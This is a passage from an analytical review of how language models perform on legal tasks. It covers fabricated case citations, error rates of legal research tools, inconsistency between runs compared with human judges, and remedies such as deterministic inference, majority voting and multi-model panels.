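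In practice, the contradiction test missed many errors. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) checked 300 of the four models' stated holdings by hand against Westlaw, a commercial legal database. They could confirm only 42 as sound, although 115 had passed the contradiction test. At least 73 of those 115, or 63%, therefore failed the manual check.

A model's answers can also be consistent because it tends to answer yes, rather than because it can tell real cases from invented ones. When asked directly whether a case was real, GPT-3.5 answered yes for nearly every real case, but also for 66% of invented cases attributed to the Supreme Court, 80% of those attributed to appeals courts and 97% of those attributed to district courts.

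Dahl and colleagues also tested whether agreement between runs could measure a model's confidence. They sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and counted how many matched the answer at temperature zero. A well-calibrated model would be right about 80% of the time when eight of the ten matched. The average gap between agreement and accuracy was 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2. Agreement overstated accuracy in every model. GPT-4 was the most accurate model but was less well calibrated than PaLM 2 or GPT-3.5. A statistical correction reduced all four gaps to about 5 points or less, but it requires knowing the right answers to a sample of questions.

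### Research tools that search a legal database

The models in this audit answered from memory. Lawyers can also buy tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a database and adds the documents it finds to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. Before anyone had published a systematic test of these tools, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, made similar claims.

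In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools on 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly in advance so they could not later pick only the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice. Another 70 concerned law that differs between places or has changed over time, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 rested on a false premise.

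The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. For example, the Constitution does protect same-sex marriage, but an answer that cites *Miranda v. Arizona* for this is a hallucination. They counted refusals and unsourced correct answers as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
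|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database. But Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's low rate mainly because it often failed to answer. It searched only practice guides written by the company's own lawyers, and nearly half of its complete answers were wrong.

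The Westlaw tool's higher rate is partly due to its longer answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. A longer answer has more statements that can be false. If both tools made errors at the same rate per word, the difference in length would raise the rate from 17% to about 26%, an increase that covers roughly half of the gap between them.

Some of the errors would mislead a lawyer who did not read the sources. The Westlaw tool described the US Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* as the opposite of what it was. It also described Nebraska's highest court as having reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

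The vendors' best objection is to the definition of hallucination. When LexisNexis released a second version of its tool, it wrote that "our promise is not perfection" and promised only that the linked citations would be free of hallucination. If this means only that every link leads to a real document, a tool could keep the promise and still have a 17% error rate. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could meet this standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question. In one test, they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, and it returned a real case decided by a different judge.

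The narrow definition is useful to a court that wants to know whether a cited case exists, but it is little help to a client, who needs the case to support the argument. One Thomson Reuters executive also appeared to use "hallucination" only for invented authorities, while another applied it to any plausible but completely false response.

Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the first results appeared, so the researchers tested this tool in May 2024, a month or more after the others. The results apply to the products as they were then. The researchers tested each question only once, so the results don't show whether a lawyer who asked again would have received the same error.

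### Newer models and a growing number of court filings

Liu and colleagues measured how false legal citations changed over eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each version had been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They gave the models 92 requests to draft legal documents, modeled on real filings in which courts had found invented citations. They looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations and counted those that matched no real case or gave a real case the wrong name.

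About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were to invented or misnamed cases. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase too large to attribute to chance. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would contain at least one such error 12% of the time at GPT-4o's rate and 49% of the time at GPT-5.1's. Newer versions also cite more cases per document. These rates exclude citations to real cases that don't support the argument, so the true error rate is higher. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.1, and the trend may not have continued.

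Models also seem to cite statutes more accurately than cases. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent that models mentioned in their essays. The models misnamed or misquoted 66.9% of the precedents but 14.8% of the laws. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did worse than the others, so reasoning before answering did not solve the problem.

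Invented citations keep reaching the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, 1,264 of them from 2026. Some come from experienced lawyers, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) mentions filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026.

The tracker doesn't show that models are getting worse, because more people now use AI to write court papers, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented cases. KQED reported in November 2026, in a story listed by Stanford HAI, that more than a third of that year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI use. The number of bad filings could grow even while the error rate falls. Every case in the tracker also required someone to file what a model invented without checking it.

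AI models also make mistakes when checking legal writing for errors. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs and asked models to find them using CourtListener, a free database. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained one. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of the passages it flagged contained one. One reason for false alarms is that CourtListener is incomplete. Of 132 genuine citations missing from the database, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% as invented and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

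The published rates therefore differ in what they count as well as in which systems they cover.

| What the rate counts | Systems tested | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| False answers about randomly chosen federal cases | Four models from 2023, from memory | 58% to 88% |
| Answers with any false or wrongly sourced statement | Three legal research tools from 2024 | 17% to 33% |
| Citations that match no case or have the wrong name | Eight versions of ChatGPT, 2023 to 2025 | 1.2% to about 25% |
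| False references to precedents | Models writing Japanese bar exam essays | 66.9% |

Rates are comparable only within a row, where the systems had the same questions and graders. *Commit or Abstain?* puts the 17% to 33% for research tools next to the 58% or more for general models, but the tools were tested on research questions and the general models on questions about random cases. Searching a database may therefore not be the only reason for the tools' lower rates. The comparison with GPT-4 on the same 202 questions is fairer, and it also favors the tools.

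### Consistently right and consistently wrong

Fabrication fell from 25% to 1.23% between model versions, and better models might also repeat fewer of their mistakes. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* tests this on current models. The models read a contract and decide whether it supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention the subject. The main test collected twelve labels for each of 30 contracts, using four versions of the request.

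OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rarely contradicted itself. When it received exactly the same request twice, its labels differed in 10 of 360 pairs (2.8%), compared with 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 6.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and 11% for a small Qwen model. But 85 of Astra's 360 responses (24%) were wrong, and checking for contradictions would have missed most of these errors because 72 of them came from six contracts that it mislabeled all twelve times.

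The researchers extended the test to another 93 contracts with four systems, including Jev, which chooses from fixed options instead of writing text. The fourth column of the table, calculated from the published counts, shows how often the systems were right when their twelve labels were not all the same.

| System | Contracts with twelve identical labels, of 93 | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest | Share of all errors that come from labels wrong all twelve times |
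|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 | 92% | 51% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 89% | 50% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 | 86% | 56% | 61% |
| Jev | 84 | 80% | 33% | 74% |

Disagreement between runs is a useful warning of error. Sonnet was right 92% of the time when all its labels matched and about half the time when they didn't, so a reviewer with limited time should start with the contracts where the labels varied. But checking only those contracts would miss 42% of Sonnet's errors and 74% of Jev's. A buyer who chose the most consistent of the four systems, Jev, would have chosen the least accurate.

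Some of these consistent errors resemble fabrication. For 13 of the 17 contracts that Jev got wrong every time, the annotators found that the contract didn't mention the subject, but Jev kept answering that it settled the question. Other errors may be reasonable readings, since the annotators' labels are also legal interpretations and some contracts are ambiguous.

### When both answers can be defended

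A contradiction between two answers proves that one is false only if the question has one right answer. Dahl and colleagues assume it does when they write that two contradictory answers can't both be correct. The assumption is safe for the name of a judge or the year of a decision, but not for Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's appeals that split the judges, where the contradiction test would count defensible judgments as hallucinations.

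*Large Legal Fictions* shares all four of its authors with *Hallucination-Free?*, which instead relies on grading by hand. Magesh and colleagues point out that legal questions often have no single clear answer. They also reject methods that let a tool check itself, including comparisons between its own answers, because someone has to read the cited authorities to know whether they support the claim. This is a sound reason to grade by hand, but it took several legally trained people to grade four systems on 202 questions, while comparing answers takes little enough work to use on thousands of questions.

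It can be hard to tell whether two statements of a holding contradict each other, because lawyers can describe the same decision more broadly or more narrowly. In one answer about a dispute within the Serbian Orthodox Church, the holding barred courts from intervening in the appointment and removal of clergy. In another, it also covered church doctrine and administration. GPT-4 judged the two answers consistent, but it may have been stricter with other pairs, and some of the contradictions it counted could be differences in emphasis. The different lists of main issues that two runs extracted from the Italian tax judgments could also be differences in emphasis. For the holdings, though, such differences can't explain much of the result, because the check against Westlaw found more errors than the contradiction test had.

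Whether one of two conflicting answers must be false therefore depends on what they disagree about. If one dates a decision to 1994 and the other to 1996, or if they describe the same statute differently, at least one is wrong, and a lawyer can look it up. If they agree on the facts and the law but weigh the arguments differently, as in the split appeals, there may be no false statement.

Whether a legal question is open can also depend on how much it specifies. Appeals courts disagree about whether pointing a gun at a cashier counts as physical restraint, so a model could defensibly answer yes or no. But the Eleventh Circuit has held that it does, so a model that answers no when asked about that court's holding has misstated the law. Whether the Eleventh Circuit was right is still an open question.

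## Comparisons with human judges and lay readers

Whether a model counts as unstable depends partly on how stable people are, and the 500 split appeals allow a crude comparison. When a panel divides two to one, the dissenter disagrees with both colleagues, so two of the three pairs of judges (67%) disagree. On the same appeals, two runs of GPT-4o gave conflicting answers between 4% and 23% of the time.

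This comparison favors the model because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose appeals on which the judges had disagreed. Three other judges might have been unanimous on many of them. A fairer test would use the same cases for people and models, selected without regard to whether either group agrees.

### A war crimes appeal and a car accident

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly modified version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. Each judge saw one of four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic in legally irrelevant ways, and the lower court's decision either followed a weak precedent or went against it. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the share of judges who upheld the decision differed by 45 percentage points between the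 two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons did not mention the defendants' characteristics.

Judges who read about the same defendant must also have disagreed with each other, because two rates 45 points apart can't both be 0% or 100%. Depending on where the rates lie, two judges with the same defendant would have reached opposite results 25% to 40% of the time on average. The 45-point gap is a rough estimate because there were only about 16 judges per defendant, and the true gap could be as small as 15 points or as large as 75.

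In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the same appeal. Unlike the judges, it was strongly influenced by precedent and not by sympathy. Law students had behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o act more like the judges, for example by asking it to predict how a panel would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), it sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

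GPT-4o did better than the judges on invariance and change alignment, the two measures from the Chinese criminal cases. It ignored an irrelevant change and responded to a legal one. Posner and Saran nevertheless conclude that it is the worse judge. Norton and Rapoport (2025), a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote Posner and Saran's argument that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome.

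That defense would be stronger if the judges had said what they were doing. A judge who openly refuses to apply a harsh rule gives the losing side something to appeal, but these judges wrote about precedent and policy and didn't mention the defendant. Norton describes a more open way to handle a bad rule. She follows the binding precedent, may add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, and might urge the higher court to reconsider.

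The other experiment concerned choice of law, the rules that determine which state's law governs a dispute. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. The accident and the parties' shared home involved Kansas and Nebraska. The experiment varied whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota and which side was more sympathetic. Wyoming uses a fixed rule, the law of the place of the accident, while South Dakota uses a flexible standard, the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did.

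Posner and Saran then gave this case to GPT-5. By their count, the judges followed the law 52% of the time and GPT-5 100% of the time, so GPT-5's outcome never varied between runs on the same version of the case. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, contrasts the models' complete consistency with the judges' inconsistency.

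The 52% figure measures how often the judges followed the law, not how consistent they were with each other. One state capped damages and the other did not, and the balanced design suggests that the law called for a cap in about half of the versions. If the judges all awarded full compensation every time, they would follow the law about half the time and never disagree with each other. They would follow it equally often if they all tossed coins, but any two of them would then disagree half the time.

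The real judges were probably somewhere in between. In a 2021 version of the paper, Klerman and Spamann report that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. In a later summary, Spamann and Klerman (2023) add that decisions were less predictable than they had expected, even under seemingly clear rules. They also found that judges who should have used the flexible standard tended to apply the law of the place of the accident. Posner and Saran count such departures as errors, though they accept that a judge applying a flexible standard may be using the discretion it allows.

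### One judge twice or two judges once

In both experiments, each judge decided one version once. When two judges given the same version disagreed, they may have held different views of the law, or one of them might have decided differently on another day. Rerunning a model is like having one judge decide the same file again after forgetting the first decision, while switching models is more like going to a different judge.

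A conflict rate between different judges has a different meaning from a conflict rate for a single judge. Suppose that half of a court's judges would favor the plaintiff in a case 90% of the time, and the other half would do so 10% of the time. Two plaintiffs with identical claims would get different results 50% of the time if their judges were randomly assigned, but 18% of the time if the same judge heard both claims. A model that favored one side in 90% of its runs would be as consistent as any single judge on this court, and it would treat the two plaintiffs more equally than the court does. A model whose runs were evenly split would treat them as unequally as the court does, but unlike the individual judges, it would not favor either side.

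Someone concerned with equal treatment should compare a model with the whole court, while someone who wants to know whether it gives a settled answer should compare it with a single judge. Lawyers can study a judge's past decisions and advise their clients accordingly, but if a model's runs split evenly between answers, studying past runs won't help predict the next one.

Researchers have much more evidence about differences between judges than about a single judge's inconsistency, because a judge who saw the same file twice would remember it. *The Judge Variable* (2025) notes that even asking several judges to decide the same case under controlled conditions has proven impractical. It instead trains a separate model on each judge's past decisions and compares how these models decide the same case. This can show that two judges have different habits, but not how often either would reverse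 a decision on another day.

Researchers have looked for day-to-day inconsistency in court records. In the best-known study, from 2011, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso found that the share of favorable parole rulings fell steadily during a session and recovered after the judges' meal breaks. Norton says that training for new judges covers hunger and tiredness. But in a reply to the study the same year, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard argued that the order of the cases was not random and that it explained much of the pattern. If weaker cases tend to come later in a session, favorable rulings would become rarer even if hunger had no effect on the judges.

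Arbel and Hoffman cite this exchange along with a 2018 study by Eren and Mocan, who found that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. Case order is a less plausible explanation for this result, because an upset loss has no obvious effect on which cases come up the next week. The closest parallel in a model may be the other users' requests that happen to be processed in the same batch. A litigant can't argue about the football score or the batch, because neither is in the case file.

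*Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reviews experiments and court data and concludes that judges rely heavily on intuition, rule more favorably for sympathetic litigants, and decide differently depending on their own demographic characteristics and those of the litigants. Not all of this is inconsistency, because if every judge favored sympathetic litigants to the same degree, two judges with the same file would still agree. This shared bias would, however, resemble a model's sensitivity to wording, where an irrelevant feature of the file changes the answer in a predictable direction.

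A judge's change of mind can also be legitimate. Norton has been surprised by how often she expected to rule one way and then ruled the other after hearing the evidence and arguments. In those cases she had learned something new, whereas a model that changes its answer on a rerun was given the same text both times.

### Why less variation is not always better

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports the broadest comparison of people and models. Its six experiments used short written cases and collected about 50,000 decisions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople, and legal professionals including judges. The models' decisions varied far less than people's did.

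Some of this consistency depended on the instructions. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, they largely ignored justice, and when told to decide according to justice, they disregarded the legal rules. People weighed the two against each other. A study that uses a single instruction can therefore find very little variation even if a different instruction would change many of the answers. The two instructions differ in meaning, so this is not instability under rephrasing. But a court that used a model would have to pick an instruction, and whoever wrote it would decide in advance how to weigh law against justice, which judges now do case by case.

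Supplying precedents or requiring reasons also had little effect on the models. This seems to conflict with Posner and Saran's finding that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o, which both studies tested. The difference may be because the short cases already stated a clear rule, so a precedent added little.

Katz and Zamir consider consistency generally a virtue but also discuss its shortcomings. A mistake by a very consistent model affects every litigant with the same kind of case. Judges who disagree also alert higher courts to a question that needs an answer. If every court consulted the same model and got the same debatable answer, the question might wrongly appear settled.

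Low variation can also make a model look accurate. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study presents this closeness as a sign of greater accuracy, but acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence.

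A consistent model can easily pass this test of accuracy. Suppose the judges' sentences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. They would then differ from their mean by about 2.4 years on average. A model that always gave two years more than the mean would score better than the judges on this measure, even though it was too harsh every time.

The same issue affects a comparison between models and laypeople. In one part of his study, Choi asked models and laypeople about ordinary meaning, using questions that divide people, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman used his data to calculate how far a typical respondent was from the average human answer.

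| Respondent | Distance from the average human answer |
|---|---|
| Typical person | 21 to 23 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.1 points |

Arbel and Hoffman use these figures to argue that critics hold models to a standard that people don't meet. That argument is fair when the alternative is to ask one ordinary reader. But people differ from the average because they disagree with each other, and those differences mostly cancel when a researcher averages their answers. The average of 25 randomly chosen people would typically be only four or five points from the average of the whole crowd. If GPT-4.1 gives much the same answer every time, the average of 25 runs would still be nearly 20 points away.

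Choi's paraphrases measured how much one model's answer changes when someone rewords the question. The figures don't measure this for people. To make that comparison, a researcher would have to ask the same person the reworded questions too. The figures also don't show that models match people in general, since *Prompting from the bench* found a poor fit for most of the models it tested.

### Predicting a hidden contract term

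To compare people and models on questions with known answers, Arbel and Hoffman also asked people to predict a hidden contract term, as the models had done. The main experiment used disputes over three real contracts from court files.

In one dispute, a musician canceled a concert after a fall, and the booking agency still wanted its commission. In another, an injured worker hired a law firm, accepted a $60,000 settlement a day later without consulting the firm, and refused to pay its fee. In the last, a tea company told its supplier to expect demand for 110,000 extra bottles and then declined to buy them. Participants read the rest of the contract and chose one of four answers, shown in random order.

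The participants were 465 laypeople from an online survey platform, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges. Six models answered 20 times each, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. Each model run covered the bottle dispute and one of the others. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Laypeople were right 55% of the time, law students did slightly better, and lawyers reached 59%. The models were right 88.3% of the time, ranging from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

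People's accuracy depended heavily on the contract. Laypeople were right 32% of the time about the canceled concert and 71% of the time about the law firm's fee. Even on the fee, two laypeople chosen at random would have agreed only 53% to 59% of the time. The best models got every question about the fee right, so their answers never conflicted between runs.

The comparison may understate what careful human readers can do. The contracts were long, the laypeople earned about $12 an hour, and the lawyers came from the researchers' alumni connections. The differences between laypeople, students and lawyers were not statistically significant.

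The bottle dispute is an example of consistent error. The models were right in 84 of 120 runs (70%), more often than the lawyers and about as often as laypeople and students. None of those 84 runs correctly answered a follow-up question about what price the supplier could charge, and 81 of them (a stability of 96%) chose the same wrong answer, the contract price listed in the first section. People did much better on this question.

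Some of the models' agreement came from what contracts usually contain rather than from the terms of these contracts. When the researchers gave the models only a contract's title, accuracy fell to 68%, still far above chance. When they rewrote the contracts to favor the opposite side, it fell to 60%, and Arbel and Hoffman call the models "excessively obstinate" in their predictions. A model that keeps predicting the usual clause after the deal has changed will look stable, even though its answer should have changed.

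### Shared mistakes and the two sides' questions

To check whether the three contracts were unusually easy, Arbel and Hoffman hid one clause in each of 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed in 2026. Each of the six models answered once per contract. Overall accuracy was 87%, and individual models scored between 84% and 92%.

The models also tended to make the same mistakes. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.54, where 0 would mean the errors were unrelated. All six models were right on 87 contracts and wrong on five, and on two of those five they all chose the same wrong answer. If the models had been equally accurate but made their errors independently, all six would have been right on about 53 contracts, and there would almost certainly have been no contract that all six got wrong.

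In an exploratory check, a model found that all five hidden clauses reversed the usual legal or market rule. One license, for example, let the licensee pass its rights on to anyone without asking the owner. Agreement between models is therefore evidence about ordinary deals, but weaker evidence than agreement between six independent readers, especially when a contract may be unusual.

Another test is closer to litigation, where each side asks the question from its own point of view. For 145 recent contracts, Arbel and Hoffman described a dispute and asked the models in separate sessions whether party A should win and whether party B should win. The answers were consistent about 85% of the time. In the remaining 15%, the answer was yes for both parties or no for both.

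Arbel and Hoffman conclude that the framing rarely changed the answer, but in about one dispute in seven the model's answer differed depending on whose side the question named. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since asking about party A twice might also have produced different answers. Each dispute had an answer in the hidden clause, so the rate could be higher when a contract has no clause on the issue.

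The researchers also looked separately at the hardest of these disputes, counting a dispute as hard for one model if the other two models tested mostly got it wrong without seeing the contract. Showing the models the contract raised accuracy on these disputes from 26% to 49%, about the accuracy of random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

### How the choice of cases shapes the result

GPT-4o's consistency depended heavily on the cases. In the war crimes appeal, it followed precedent so consistently that no prompt could make it act like the human judges. On Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's split appeals, it was unstable on 43% of questions. The war crimes appeal focused on one easily understood legal issue, while the split appeals were close enough that small differences between runs could change the winner.

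Both kinds of finding can be true of one model. Suppose that 95% of a court's cases are easy and 5% are hard, and that the model gives the less common answer 1% of the time in easy cases and half the time in hard ones. Two runs will then conflict in 2% of the easy cases, 50% of the hard cases, and 4.4% of all cases. More than half of the conflicts will come from the hard cases. A researcher who samples all the court's cases will find near-perfect consistency, while one who samples only hard cases will find that two runs conflict as often as they agree.

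Which sample is more relevant depends on who is asking. The overall rate matters most to a company that answers routine questions about its contracts. Judges see a harder set of disputes because, as Arbel and Hoffman note, those with predictable outcomes tend to settle before a decision. The set is harder still on appeal.

In the hardest cases, human judges may be no more predictable than models. Posner seems to accept this, but he still wants a person to decide a close call: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Part of his objection is that the reasons a model gives may not be what led to its decision. The same is true of people. In the war crimes appeal, the judges' decisions depended heavily on which defendant they read about, but their written reasons never mentioned it.

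## Voting, fixed settings and consistency training as remedies

Some of the variation described so far comes from how companies run their models, and they could remove it by running the models differently. Variation that comes from wording is harder to remove. Answers that a model gets wrong every time are the hardest to fix, because most remedies work by making answers agree with each other, and these answers already agree.

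### Making one prompt repeatable

A seed is the number from which a program generates its random draws. With the same seed, a program that samples at a temperature of 1 makes the same draws on every run. But the seed doesn't control the scores those draws apply to, and at temperature zero there are no draws. GPT-4o, for example, was unstable on many of the split appeals despite its fixed seed.

Batch-invariant computation keeps a model's token scores the same from run to run by adding numbers in the same order however many requests a server is handling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 test in which a Qwen model, asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight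 as "New York City". With batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 responses were identical, which is good evidence that changes in server load had caused the variation.

The routines slow models down somewhat. In another test, a smaller model took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests with them, compared with 26 seconds without. SGLang, a program for running language models, has since built on the routines, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A court that ran an open-weight model on its own servers could therefore get the same answer to the same text every time, at least until it changed its hardware or software. A lawyer who uses a commercial chatbot could do this only if the provider offered it.

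The main benefit of fixed settings is that other people can check the result. An opposing lawyer could send the same prompt and confirm that the model gave the answer the judge reported. The losing party couldn't win just by asking again, but it might still win by rewording the question. A repeatable model that gives "narrow" only slightly more probability than "broader" would uphold the Colorado statute on every run, but changing one advertiser's name might make it strike the statute down on every run. Litigants with similar cases almost never submit identical text, so they could still get different answers.

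Repeatability also hides how close a question was. To find out, a user has to turn sampling back on and try several seeds.

### Majority votes over one phrasing

A user can also send the same text several times and take the most common answer. If the model gives its usual answer with probability p, and the runs are independent, a vote of five runs returns that answer with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

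A five-run majority vote gives the usual answer when five, four or three of the runs do. If each run has a 70% chance of giving that answer, the probabilities of these outcomes are 0.168, 0.360 and 0.309, or about 84% in total. Two litigants with identical cases and separate five-run votes would receive different results 27% of the time (2 × 0.837 × 0.163), compared with 42% for single runs.

Each cell in the table gives the chance that the vote returns the usual answer and, in brackets, the chance that two such litigants receive different results.

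| Stability | 1 run | 5 runs | 11 runs | 101 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% (18%) | 99% (1.7%) | over 99.9% (under 0.1%) | over 99.9% (under 0.1%) |
| 70% | 70% (42%) | 84% (27%) | 92% (14%) | over 99.9% (under 0.1%) |
| 55% | 55% (49.5%) | 59% (48%) | 63% (46%) | 84% (26%) |

Voting takes far more runs on close questions than on fairly stable ones. At 55% stability, five runs barely help, and 101 runs do about as well as five at 70%. Returning the usual answer 95% of the time takes 15 runs at 70% stability and about 270 at 55%.

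*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested majority voting outside law. Two small OpenAI models chose the better of two chatbot responses on 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of runs went against the majority. The majority of 11 randomly chosen runs matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time, though the more variable tasks needed 15 runs.

A court should not adopt 11 as a safe number on this basis, because the average mixes very different tasks. Each model was perfectly consistent on eight or ten tasks, but on eight others it went against its own majority in more than 20% of runs. Where a model's answers split almost evenly, the majority of the 50 runs could also have gone the other way, so an answer that matches it might not match the majority of another 50 runs.

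The formula also fails if runs on the same day tend to agree. In the experiment where a model gave the opposite answer six days later, a vote on either day would have been unanimous or nearly so.

### Majority votes over many phrasings

Rerunning the same phrasing many times does not remove the effect of wording. In the invented example with four equally common phrasings, party 1's chance of winning a run was 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 or 0.1, depending on the phrasing. Suppose each litigant picks a phrasing at random and takes the majority answer from 101 runs. Party 1 will almost always win under the first three phrasings and lose under the fourth. Two litigants will still get different results 38% of the time, compared with 48% if each used a single run. Adding more runs will hardly lower the 38%.

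If every run in the vote instead uses a randomly chosen phrasing, party 1 wins each run with probability 0.6, whichever phrasing the litigant prefers. Two votes of 101 runs each then pick different winners only about 4% of the time.

The variance formula shows how best to spend a limited number of runs. In this example the variance was 0.095 between phrasings and 0.145 between runs of one phrasing. If a user spreads n runs evenly over k phrasings drawn from a large pool, the variance of the average answer is

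0.095/k + 0.145/n

Running one phrasing twenty times gives a variance of 0.102, while running twenty phrasings once each gives 0.012, so each run should use a new phrasing. For the same reason, half the runs should present one party's arguments first, and half should present the other's first.

In Yagubyan's tests on ten questions, each verdict was the majority of 20 runs, yet a second, equivalent set of instructions changed the verdict in 25% of cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since 20 runs don't reliably establish the majority when the runs are almost evenly split. Feng and colleagues designed their method partly to locate the instability that remains after this kind of averaging.

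If a lawyer chooses the phrasings used in a vote, they can still shop for an answer by supplying twenty that are mostly favorable. A court would need a neutral way to generate the phrasings before anyone saw the answers, and someone would have to remove those that changed the legal question. Even with a fair set, voting would not correct a bias that appears under every phrasing, such as a model's tendency to favor tenants however the question is worded.

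### Panels of different models

Asking several models might help if their mistakes were unrelated. A standard formula shows how much shared mistakes reduce the benefit. If the votes' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then K votes are worth only as much as

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of zero, five votes count as five. At 0.7 they count as 1.3, and at 0.95 as 1.04.

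*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) estimates these correlations for models that compare pairs of responses. Repeated votes from a single Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, and those from MiniMax models had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

These figures also imply that two runs of that model would give conflicting answers only about 1% to 3% of the time. The model was therefore very consistent, but it was wrong on more than half of the questions. Voting could do little to improve its accuracy because almost none of its errors came from chance.

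Mixing models from different developers also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. Yang and colleagues used the same prompt for every model, so a confusing instruction could have caused errors in several at once.

Models' errors on legal questions also appear to be correlated. On the split appeals, the three models agreed in 70% to 79% of comparisons, while each was right about half the time. This implies a correlation between their errors of about 0.4 to 0.6, so the three models together are worth about 1.5 independent votes. At the correlation of 0.54 found in the experiment with hidden contract clauses, six models would be worth 1.6 independent votes.

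Correlated errors harm consistency less than accuracy. If all the models in a vote make the same mistake on every run, every litigant gets the same wrong answer. A judge who sees three companies' models agree may mistake this for three independent confirmations.

A panel's verdict may also depend on who chose its members. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested this on 378 moves from a simulated crisis exercise similar to a wargame. Players state the odds that an action will succeed, an adjudicator turns those odds into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decides the outcome. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and compared adjudicators, including a panel that took the median ruling of four models from different developers. Removing one member changed 3.8% of outcomes on average, so no single model controlled the result. But replacing a member with a new model could have a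 larger effect, and Epstein did not test that, or rerun the panel to see how often its rulings would change.

### Sending disputed cases to a person

A court could accept the model's answer only when all five runs agree, rather than taking a majority vote, and send every other case to a person. The runs would disagree in 93% of cases at 55% stability, 83% at 70% and 41% at 90%. The rule would therefore send a person most of the close questions, which voting handles worst. At all three levels, the model would give opposite decisions to fewer than one in 500 pairs of litigants with identical cases. But people would have to decide many cases on which the model was fairly stable.

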